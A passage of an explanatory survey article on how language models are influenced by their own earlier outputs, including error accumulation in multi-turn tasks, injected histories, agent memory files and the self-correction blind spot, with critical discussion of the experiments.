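# Self-conditioning of language models on their own earlier outputs

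## How a model's own words become its input

A large language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which let a model call tools and work through a task over many steps. The model produces its reply in small pieces, and each piece is added to the input before the model computes the next. Self-conditioning is any effect that a model's own earlier output, as part of its input, has on its later output. For example, models repeat their earlier errors, stick to an answer because they have already given it, or grade their own work too leniently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, only for past errors that raise the rate of new ones.

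### Tokens, context and turns

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

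p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, whether a person typed them or the model produced them.

A model's context is all the text it receives as input when it produces its next output. In a chat, the context has to show who is speaking. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains how software takes the list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and flattens it into a single sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens between the messages. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks which is bigger, a virus or a bacterium, and the assistant answers, "A bacterium." If the user then asks, "By how much?", the model receives a marker that opens a user turn, the first question, a marker that opens an assistant turn, the words "A bacterium", another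 user marker, the words "By how much?", and an assistant marker with nothing after it. The model writes its reply after that last marker.

A user turn is a part of the conversation marked as coming from the person or program addressing the model, and an assistant turn is a part marked as coming from the model. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists two more roles, one for system messages, which carry standing instructions or a persona, and one for tool call results.

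### No record apart from the text

When the model answers "By how much?", its only evidence that it said "A bacterium" is those two words and the marks around them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so a program normally sends the full conversation with every request. In the guide's example, a first message of "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 input tokens. The follow-up request comes to 30 because it contains that greeting, the model's reply of "Hello!" and a new question, so the model's reply is now part of its input. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores this same conversation on its servers for a few minutes so that programs don't have to resend it. The guide adds that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude, because a developer can write them.

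As a model generates text, it can draw on the internal values, called activations, that it computed for earlier tokens, as well as on the text itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted representations of known concepts among these activations and found that models have some ability to recall earlier internal states and to tell them apart from text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, forced its reply to open with "Haggis is", and had it report whether someone had written the opening for it. It usually reported that someone had. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the visible text unchanged. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported interference was between 0.56 and 0.99 before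 the swap. Afterward, it was 0.16 for one topic and under 0.01 for the other four.

The activations on the question hold something like a plan for the answer, and the model can compare the answer with that plan. The plan is not a separate record, though it may seem like a memory of having meant something.

The activations on the question depend only on the tokens up to that point, so a fresh run over the same transcript recomputes the same plan. In effect, the model infers authorship by checking whether the text is what it would have written, and this inference often fails. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted assistant text that argued against preferences Claude Opus 4.5 had expressed consistently, such as one for indie games over blockbusters. When asked, the model detected the planted text in 9 to 35% of cases, and it never disowned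 its own text. Stronger prompting raised detection to 95% for planted reasoning. In longer agent transcripts, the model's judgments depended partly on stray formatting tags.

### Origin, placement and label

Text can be "the model's own" by origin, placement or label. Origin is who actually generated the text, whether this model, another model or a person. Placement is where the text appears in the context, whether in an assistant turn, a user turn, the system prompt or a tool result. Label is any explicit statement in the context about who wrote the text.

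Suppose a researcher replaces "A bacterium" with "A virus" in the virus conversation. The answer's origin is now a person, but its placement is still the assistant turn, and it has no label yet. If the user's next message begins "You just told me that viruses are bigger", the context labels the answer as the model's. If the message begins "My brother typed that answer", the context labels it as the brother's, even though its wording and placement are the same. Injected history is the name for earlier assistant turns that an experimenter has written or altered and shows to the model as its own. It lets researchers set things they otherwise could not, such as the share of errors in the model's apparent past. The reverse mismatch can occur when a user pastes a model's essay into a new chat and asks for comments, which puts text that originated with the model in a user turn.

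In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied where a claim appeared while keeping its text identical to the byte. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's reasoning, and presented it again as a user message, a tool response or a memory block in a system message. Models explicitly rejected the claim more often when it also appeared in one of these outside positions, by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant gains in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The experimenters planted the error every time, so its origin can't explain the difference. But the design changes more than placement, because the outside conditions add a second copy of the claim while the first stays in the reasoning. In a follow-up on one model, the team attributed part of the gain to the boundary around that copy and part to the role marker.

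These results suggest that models learn to attach meaning to role markers, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents them as structural delimiters with no meaning of their own.

### Why earlier text changes later text

Some influence is simply necessary. "By how much?" has no answer unless the model takes account of "A bacterium".

Models also learn from examples in the context. A developer can put a few solved cases before the real question to show the format they want, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Sinha and colleagues use this technique to make models follow a format. But a past assistant turn looks just like a solved case, even if nobody meant it as one, so after twenty curt replies, the model is likely to give another. Sinha and colleagues hypothesize that errors continue in a similar way, because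 training rewards a model for predicting what probably comes next, and a record full of errors probably continues with another error.

Unlike learning from examples, pressure toward coherence can come from a single statement. People mostly keep to a subject, a tone and an opinion within a single text, and a model that learns to predict human writing learns this too. G. and Lindsey describe an influential view, which Janus put forward in 2022 and Shanahan developed, that a language model is a simulator that can produce any of the characters in its training data. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, selects one of them. If that is right, earlier text is evidence about who is speaking. Someone who has just claimed that viruses are bigger than bacteria is probably weak on biology, and a good predictor would continue the text as that person would. The two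 explanations overlap a good deal, but an effect that builds up over many similar turns fits learning from examples better, while one that appears in full after a single answer fits coherence better.

There is also a plainer mechanism, which needs neither examples nor a character. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens; at zero the model is certain. G. and Lindsey appended single tokens to fixed contexts and measured how the entropy changed. With S for the surprise of the added token (minus the log of the probability the model had given it), they found roughly

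ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

For a token drawn at random from the model's own distribution, the surprisal S equals the entropy H on average. A less surprising token narrows the next distribution, and a more surprising one widens it. Outside chat formatting, β was close to zero, but at the start of an assistant turn it was strongly negative, so the distribution narrowed even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Many systems favour likely tokens when they sample, which keeps the input unsurprising. Under that setting, even a model without post-training grew more certain as its text went on. This doesn't mean it grew more accurate, since the text may just be becoming repetitive.

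### Exposure bias

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied small networks for summarisation, translation and image captioning. In training, such a network predicts each word of a human-written sentence from the human words before it. In use, it continues from its own predictions, including the wrong ones. It was not trained to do this, so errors accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues coined the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and use.

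"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" describes a problem with an earlier remedy, which mixed some of the model's own predictions into the training input but kept the human sentence as the target. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk", so training pushes the model towards repeating it. The paper's own method started with ordinary training, then let the model write more and more of the sequence itself and scored the complete result. It beat the baselines on all three tasks when each system took the most likely word at every step.

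Exposure bias and learning from examples both predict that errors lead to more errors, but for nearly opposite reasons. The 2015 exposure-bias account says the model makes further errors because its flawed text is unlike anything in its training data, while learning from examples implies that the model has trained on plenty of flawed text and continues it competently. The exposure-bias premise has also weakened, since reinforcement learning now trains many models on text they generate themselves. G. and Lindsey gave five post-trained models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so these models' own writing is hardly unfamiliar to them.

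### When influence counts as bias

A model's earlier answer can be good evidence. If the model looked something up or worked through a long calculation, and only the conclusion remains in the context, it should give that conclusion considerable weight. The model is biased when it gives an earlier answer more weight than the evidence behind it warrants.

A model can become overconfident by treating its own earlier answer as independent evidence. Suppose it picks the right one of two options 70% of the time, and it has picked A. Its confidence in A should be 70%. Now it sees the question again with its answer beneath. If it works out the question afresh, again favours A, and counts the visible answer as an independent second opinion, the odds go from 7:3 to 49:9 and its confidence rises to about 84%. The increase is unjustified because the same model considered the same question twice, and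 anything that misled it the first time would probably mislead it again.

Experiments therefore need a baseline for judging whether a model gives its earlier answer too much weight. Researchers can ask the same question without the earlier answer, attribute the same answer to someone else, or calculate how far new information should move a reasonable judge. The results are harder to interpret when the earlier answer was planted, because a model that trusts it may be reasoning sensibly from the false premise that it produced the answer itself, and competently. A baseline is also hard to apply to matters of taste, such as opinions about indie games, because no fact makes the earlier answer right or wrong and the user may want consistency.

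### How old text enters a new session

Everything so far happens within one conversation, but agent memory extends the process to later ones. An agent stores text in one session, and software copies it into the context of a later session without changing the model's weights.

Agent software varies in where it puts saved files in the model's input. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context and loads project instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that Claude has written for itself. According to Anthropic's support pages, the instruction file arrives as a user message directly after the system prompt. With Anthropic's separate memory tool for developers, Claude requests a stored file and gets its contents back as a tool result. *Agent runtime*, the documentation for another agent system, OpenClaw,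 describes how the software inserts several files into the system prompt on the first turn of a session. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. Users can edit these files, and so can an agent with write access to its workspace, so they are a natural place for self-descriptions, which are statements an agent writes about its own traits, values, abilities or history.

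All of these arrangements return the agent's earlier text in positions normally used for user, tool or operator text, rather than as an assistant turn. Results from injected assistant turns therefore may not apply to agent memory.

Labels can also be wrong about who wrote a text. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md to users as "instructions you write", but users can have Claude draft the file with a single command. If the context repeats that description, the model receives its own text labeled as the user's. A file's author can also be unclear, since the file may outlast the model that wrote it or have several authors. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent loads up to 2,200 characters of its own notes into the system prompt, warns against letting two agents share one memory directory, because each would build on the other's entries until the notes contained things that neither the agents nor the user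 had written.

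## Errors that lead to more errors in a running sum

A model working through a long task will eventually make a mistake because it has so many chances to. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Sinha and colleagues studied whether one mistake also makes the next more likely. They had models keep a running total, a task so simple that a model could hardly fail it for lack of knowledge or planning.

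### The task

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a random whole number from −99 to 99. The total starts at zero. Each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with only the new total. A few solved examples at the top of the prompt show the format.

One of the dictionaries includes "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64). If the user sends these words in that order, the right replies are 88, 57 and −7. If the model instead answers 67 in the second turn, it should still subtract 64 in the third, and Sinha and colleagues count 3 as correct. Their measure, turn accuracy, concerns only the change from one total to the next. A single mistake can leave every later total wrong without lowering turn accuracy in those turns, so a drop in turn accuracy means the model is making new mistakes.

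The team used 100 versions of the task to test open models from two families, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

When tested on each half of the task separately, models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns. When the user supplied the numbers, so that the model only had to add each one to its own previous total, accuracy slowly declined, though less than in the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty keeping the total up to date while also looking things up.

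### What a constant error rate would predict

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting that equal to s, the success rate one requires, and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases H from 69 steps to 693. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy looks negligible on a test of short questions, even though it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

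The formula only holds if the steps are independent. If accuracy falls with each error, the chance of getting step 40 right depends on how steps 1 to 39 went, and no single p describes the run. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 90% afterwards would make about 4.3 errors on average over 100 steps, compared with 1 at a constant 99%.

Its horizon is still 69 steps, though, because H depends only on runs without any mistake. Self-conditioning on errors changes what happens after the first mistake, so horizon length does not measure it.

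For the same reason, past errors can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. A model with constant accuracy would need to be right in fewer than 95.5% of turns to have made an error in half its runs by turn 15, and Qwen3-32B was close to perfect in turn 1. This may be partly because turn 1 is easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the first reply requires a lookup but no addition.

### Injected histories

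Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Length alone could have caused this, since models often do worse as their input grows. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues injected histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. The contexts are about equally long at that turn, so length can't explain a difference in accuracy between histories.

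After a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value because of length. It fell consistently further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose.

Larger models were more accurate over long runs but no more robust to earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they lost accuracy as the share of errors in it rose. According to one caption, scale increases self-conditioning. The evidence for that may be weak, since a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose.

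The gradual decline fits learning from examples. Sinha and colleagues also compare it to the way models' personalities drift over long conversations, here toward a personality that makes errors. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the second could also produce a gradual decline, as more errors are stronger evidence of a careless speaker.

Planted errors may not affect a model the way its own errors do. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that seeing a failed move in a game's transcript made a model more likely to play that move if it would never have chosen it, but less likely if the move was the model's own likely mistake. Describing the failure abstractly, without naming the move, did not have this double effect. Injected histories could therefore overstate the harm done by a model's natural mistakes. In a running sum, however, the right answer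 changes every turn, so copying an exact earlier reply matters less than it does in these games.

### Thinking mode

Qwen3 in thinking mode did not self-condition. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation of a text. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The team read the reasoning texts and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

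If a model recomputes the whole sum at each turn, it has to add a hundred numbers at turn 100, which is feasible only with thinking. Without thinking, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed when a single turn contained more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words in one turn and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, at an accuracy of at least 80%.

In the example above, a model that ignores the false 67 and recomputes the sum from the start will answer −7. That is the true total, but turn accuracy as the paper defines it would count the answer as wrong, because the change from 67 to −7 isn't −64. The paper doesn't explain how it treats such cases. Perhaps the models did use the last total after all, or perhaps the scoring accepted the true one.

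Reasoning alone does not seem to be enough to stop errors from leading to more errors. The team also asked Gemma3 models, which lack this training, to think step by step, and gave them histories with machine-written reasoning that contained errors. Accuracy still fell as the errors increased. But these models also had the earlier reasoning in their context. When the team removed it, the models imitated the bare answers in their history and stopped reasoning, even though they had been told to reason. The Gemma3 models thus differed from Qwen3's thinking mode in both training and context, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two matters. Leaving the old reasoning in the context of a Qwen3 thinking model would be a more direct test.

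### Checking the total or hiding the past

To reduce these errors, Sinha and colleagues had models verify their last total at every turn, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before handling the new word. For Gemma3 with step-by-step reasoning, this raised accuracy in the early turns, but the checks used so much context that the models ran out sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models barely benefited. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors, and they had little to gain from it because they did not self-condition.

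A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, worked better. On Gemma3-12B, the smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. This method suits the running sum unusually well because each answer requires only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. It is less suited to an agent that needs a detail from fifty steps ago, which a small window would have dropped.

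It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from hiding errors, because a smaller window shortens the context too, and performance was worse with longer contexts even when the history was fully correct. A fairer test would replace the hidden turns with filler of the same length. Every window still includes the most recent turn, so if the total there is wrong, the model can make every later addition correctly and still finish with the wrong sum.

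The team also sampled several answers per turn from Gemma3-12B and kept the most common one, using about as much text in total as step-by-step reasoning would have taken. This helped only slightly, which suggests that many of the errors were not due only to chance in sampling.

### Estimates for agents

A running sum is very different from the work people give to agents, so Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks. They manually reviewed failed runs that another team had annotated, to find those whose annotations described an agent repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. The runs came from GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

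By this reading, about 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of the ALFWorld failures and 33% of the WebShop failures resembled self-conditioning. The paper's limitations section says that this demonstrates a significant failure mode, which is too strong because nobody reran these tasks with the mistakes removed from the context. An agent may repeat a bad search because the earlier ones are in its context, or because it can't find a better one and would have made the same search in a fresh session. The sample also leaves out runs in which an agent made a mistake and recovered, so it can't show how often one error leads to another. The team also notes that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

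### A counter that continues from a wrong number

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested one of the same models, Qwen3-8B without thinking, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had come up before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies, including the mistakes, stayed in its history.

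In 20 runs on each of two machines, the model got the counter right at all 8,000 steps per machine. It got the code or the sum wrong in 0.7 to 0.8% of the cases where it had to give them. These errors did not spread to the counter on the same line, and they did not clearly become more frequent late in a run.

Errors in spotting duplicates became roughly ten times as frequent after step 200, partly because some duplicates then referred to codes from hundreds of steps before. Serval also did a count using only steps with no earlier error of any kind. On one machine, the error rate in these steps still rose, from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can get worse late in a task even without past mistakes to imitate.

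Serval tested what the model's count depended on by altering it. At some point after step 100, the model's latest reply was changed in its history so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In 20 parallel runs, each later message began with an exact reminder of the last valid count, and all 20 returned to the true count, usually at the next step.

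Sinha and colleagues' measure would give the uncorrected runs a perfect score, because the model correctly added one each time. Serval's experiment shows an error persisting rather than causing new errors. This persistence may not be a fault in the model's reasoning, since the task requires it to carry the previous value forward.

Together, the two studies suggest that a correct history helps a model stay correct, just as a wrong one leads it to make more errors. The evidence that a correct history helps is weaker. Serval draws no conclusion from the perfect counter alone because adding one is so easy, and attributes the contrast with the running sum to difficulty, since the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition every turn. A correct history also did little to prevent errors once something else disturbed the model. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the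 counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, although every earlier count in the history had been right.

An exact reminder before each message prevented this. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and the counter failed in 19 of 20 runs. A single reminder, given right after the first error, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the counter went wrong, 5 never recovered, 4 recovered and later relapsed, 4 stayed correct to the end, 1 recovered only briefly, and 1 had its error too late to judge whether it would recover. The single reminder conflicts with the wrong count in the model's own last reply, and the model often continues from the wrong count.

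In all these experiments, the experimenter supplied the correct count. An ordinary agent would need another reliable source, such as a program that counts.

### The same errors from someone else

Neither study shows that it matters whose errors they are. In the running sum, every wrong total appeared in an assistant turn. The model may have done worse because the errors appeared to be its own, or because its context contained many wrong totals. Testing this would require showing the model the same totals at the same points but attributing them to the user or to another program.

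Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, come closer to that comparison. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems with a wrong answer, presented as either the model's earlier reply or the user's suggestion. On questions about shapes in space, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the mistake was the model's and 39% when it was the user's. On programming problems, it fell by 36% after five wrong replies from the model and by 45% after a single wrong suggestion from the user.

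So wrong answers substantially hurt performance even when they don't appear to be the model's own. Their origin and placement could still matter, because the conditions differ in other ways. One uses five replies and another uses a single suggestion, and a user who says "I think the answer is 12" may also be pressuring the model to agree.

Small open models gave mixed results. Nam and colleagues counted how many of these models' wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions repeated the planted mistake. For Gemma2-9B, the share was 70% after two wrong assistant turns and 56% after one wrong suggestion by the user. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 58% after the assistant turns and 89% after the user's suggestion.

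All seven small models did worse with more repetition. With Gemma2-9B, the share of wrong answers that matched the planted one rose to 90% after five assistant turns and 99% after ten. This resembles the effect of a higher error rate in the running sum, but this task is easier to fail by imitation. The same question recurs with the same wrong answer, so a model only has to copy it, whereas in the running sum it has to produce a new wrong number.

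### Mistakes with effects outside the text

No one seems to have published a replication of the running-sum test on models from 2026. The nearest test is in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), where Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues point out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from injected histories, with no environment that the errors could change. A mistake in a running sum exists only in the text, but when an agent books the wrong venue, the booking remains even if someone edits the transcript.

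In the experiment, an agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and 319 runs were stopped after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from copies of the same state, with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries (usually three) that were correct at the end.

The models got 50% of these entries right when the history was left unchanged, with the mistake included. The score fell to 44% when the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This suggests that the visible mistake was not the main problem, since hiding it should then have helped. A truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length that contained no information.

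The models may have treated the falsified entry as finished and left it alone. That can't fully explain the loss, because most of it came from other entries. Pakhomov and colleagues say they have no mechanism for the loss. By contrast, most of the benefit of the truthful note came from the one entry it named.

This does not contradict the running-sum result, because Pakhomov and colleagues changed one mistake per history, did not vary the error rate, and used histories from other models. But their finding limits the advice we can draw from the sliding window. Removing an error from the context is safe when the error exists only there. If it has also changed a file, a database or a booking, the agent needs the record of its mistake to correct it.

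In a further experiment, on a set of simulated everyday apps, the team varied both the reported result of an action and its actual result. After an agent had written something to a database, they either kept or undid the change, and separately told the next model that the operation had succeeded or failed. When the change had been undone, the model completed 28% of tasks after a false report of success and 45% after a truthful report of failure. When the change was in place, it completed 49% after a truthful report of success and 38% after a false report of failure. Only the failure message said that no data had changed, which may explain part of the gap.

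## Finding faults in its own text and in the same text from outside

A mistake in the context does less harm if the model notices and corrects it, but models often fail to do so even when they know enough to. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended wrong answers with false claims that the same models usually rejected when asked about them separately.

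### Defending a wrong first answer

In one of the team's examples, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When the team asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

Zhang and colleagues expected this on questions that lead the model to answer before explaining, and whose answers take more steps of calculation than the model can carry out while producing one token. The first word is then little better than a guess, and the explanation has to follow from it.

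They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions of this kind. The first set was about prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the second about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third about whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, chosen so that supporting a wrong answer would require a specific false claim, such as a flight that isn't on the list. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 17%.

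The team then extracted the false claims from the explanations and asked the model about them in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Llama-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%. They call such claims "snowballed hallucinations", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

A tendency to say "no" could explain part of the result for primes, because "no" is the wrong answer to "Is 10733 prime?" and the right answer to "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" It can't explain the results for the senator and flight questions, where the models had first wrongly said "yes".

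When asked to think step by step, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still involved a claim it could reject when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues also found that both models were wrong more than half the time when one question included three numbers, states or routes, even with the step-by-step prompt.

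Zhang and colleagues attribute the false claims to a pressure for consistency, since a coherent explanation has to support the "No" already in the context. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a different account, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with a false continuation, regardless of who wrote the false text, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

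The experiment doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because the new session omits the wrong "No" and uses an easier question than the original. A better test would present the same error in the same context, once as the model's own and once as somebody else's.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses a test along these lines. In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is "The answer is 3." Tsui put this sentence either at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued, or at the end of the user's message, which the model then answered in its own turn. In the paper's example, when the error was in the model's own reply, the model stopped after it, leaving 3 as its answer. When the error was in the user's message, the model objected and answered 2.

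The test has 286 trivial items like this one. It also has 1,313 math word problems, for which GPT-4.1 wrote solutions with a mistake in them, and 448 harder math problems with mistakes that language models had really made. A model succeeds if it arrives at the right final answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

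At 0, the model recovers equally well from both. At 1, it never recovers from an error in its own turn.

On the word problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 97.4% of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 65.5% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.655 / 0.974 = 32.8%. Across the three sets of problems, the blind spot averaged 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. Four open models also had an average blind spot of about 63% on puzzles that required logical deduction or keeping track of shuffled objects.

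Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, the same drop in accuracy gives a weaker model a larger blind spot. On the harder math problems, moving the error from the user's message to the model's turn lowered Haiku's accuracy from 38.2% to 8.0% and Sonnet's from 87.7% to 57.6%. Both dropped by about 30 percentage points, but the blind spot is 79% for Haiku and 34% for Sonnet.

Moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message also moves a turn boundary, although Tsui describes the role marker as the only difference between the conditions. The model can correct the user's error in a new turn, but to correct its own it has to contradict itself partway through a turn. After "The answer is 3." the reply looks complete, so the most likely next token may well be the one that ends it, whereas a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 has practically asked for a correction. Tsui concedes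 that the design can't separate role from position, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

The boundary probably matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues repeated an agent's false claim outside its reasoning and attributed part of the resulting gain to the boundary. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the model began a new turn after either its own mistake or the user's, and large models did about as badly in both cases. So some of the blind spot may come from the difficulty of changing course in the middle of a reply.

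### Appending "Wait"

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the planted error, still in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot of the 14 open models by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The table shows the models' average share of correct final answers.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
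| Word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder math problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The error was in the same place with and without "Wait", so its position doesn't make correction impossible. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. All three words keep the reply going and signal a change of direction. Testing a neutral word such as "So" would show how much of the gain comes just from keeping the models from stopping.

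Every item in the test contains an error, which favors any method that makes a model change its answer. When the question is which of two numbers is larger, a model that always switched after "Wait" would always be right. Switching isn't enough on the word problems, because the model still has to find the right answer. The test can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct solution, which anyone would need to know before appending it routinely.

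### Training on polished answers

According to Tsui, models don't correct their own errors because they have seen so few examples of self-correcting replies. People who write or rate sample answers for post-training prefer error-free ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in post-training datasets. In five ordinary datasets, most examples had none of these words, and at least 95% had no more than one. In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the median counts per example were 30 and 170.

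To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the word problems, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller, but most of the change is a real improvement. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with math, so the model can't simply have learned more math. This is much stronger evidence than the word counts, and it supports a 2023 proposal by Zhang and colleagues to train models on a wrong solution followed by an apology and the right one.

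Models trained to reason had a small blind spot, and some did better when the error was in their own turn. Training doesn't fully explain this. Qwen3-14B uses the same weights whether thinking mode is on or off, yet with an error in its own turn, it reached the right answer in 84% of cases with thinking and 12% without. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, Qwen3 models were also unaffected by their earlier errors only in thinking mode. Such a model has evidently learned to correct itself, but mainly does so in the kind of text in which it learned to.

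Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With h for the model's activations at the last token of the error, the average difference between the two placements over N problems is

d = (1/N) Σ (h in the model's turn − h in the user's message)

Tsui then subtracted a multiple of d from the activations while the model read an error in its own turn. This made the model's internal state more like its state after a user's error, without changing the text. On the word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 1.9%. Subtracting a larger multiple of d raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than half of the 65.2% Llama achieved on errors in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it seems to work in a different way.

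At the vector's highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before it corrected the error, as though its own text were a message to answer. The vector therefore seems to carry information about where a turn begins and ends, which makes it hard to interpret as representing only who is speaking. It still clearly affects whether the model corrects an error.

### A formal account that does not fit

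Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations and ask whether it grows or shrinks as the text goes on. If h₀, h₁, …, h_T are the activations at successive steps, the effect of the initial disturbance on the last step is

F = J_T × … × J₁, where J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_{t−1}

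The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, a disturbance dies away as F is applied repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then grows until it dominates the model's predictions. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction exactly when κ, the relative size of its effect on the activations, exceeds (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

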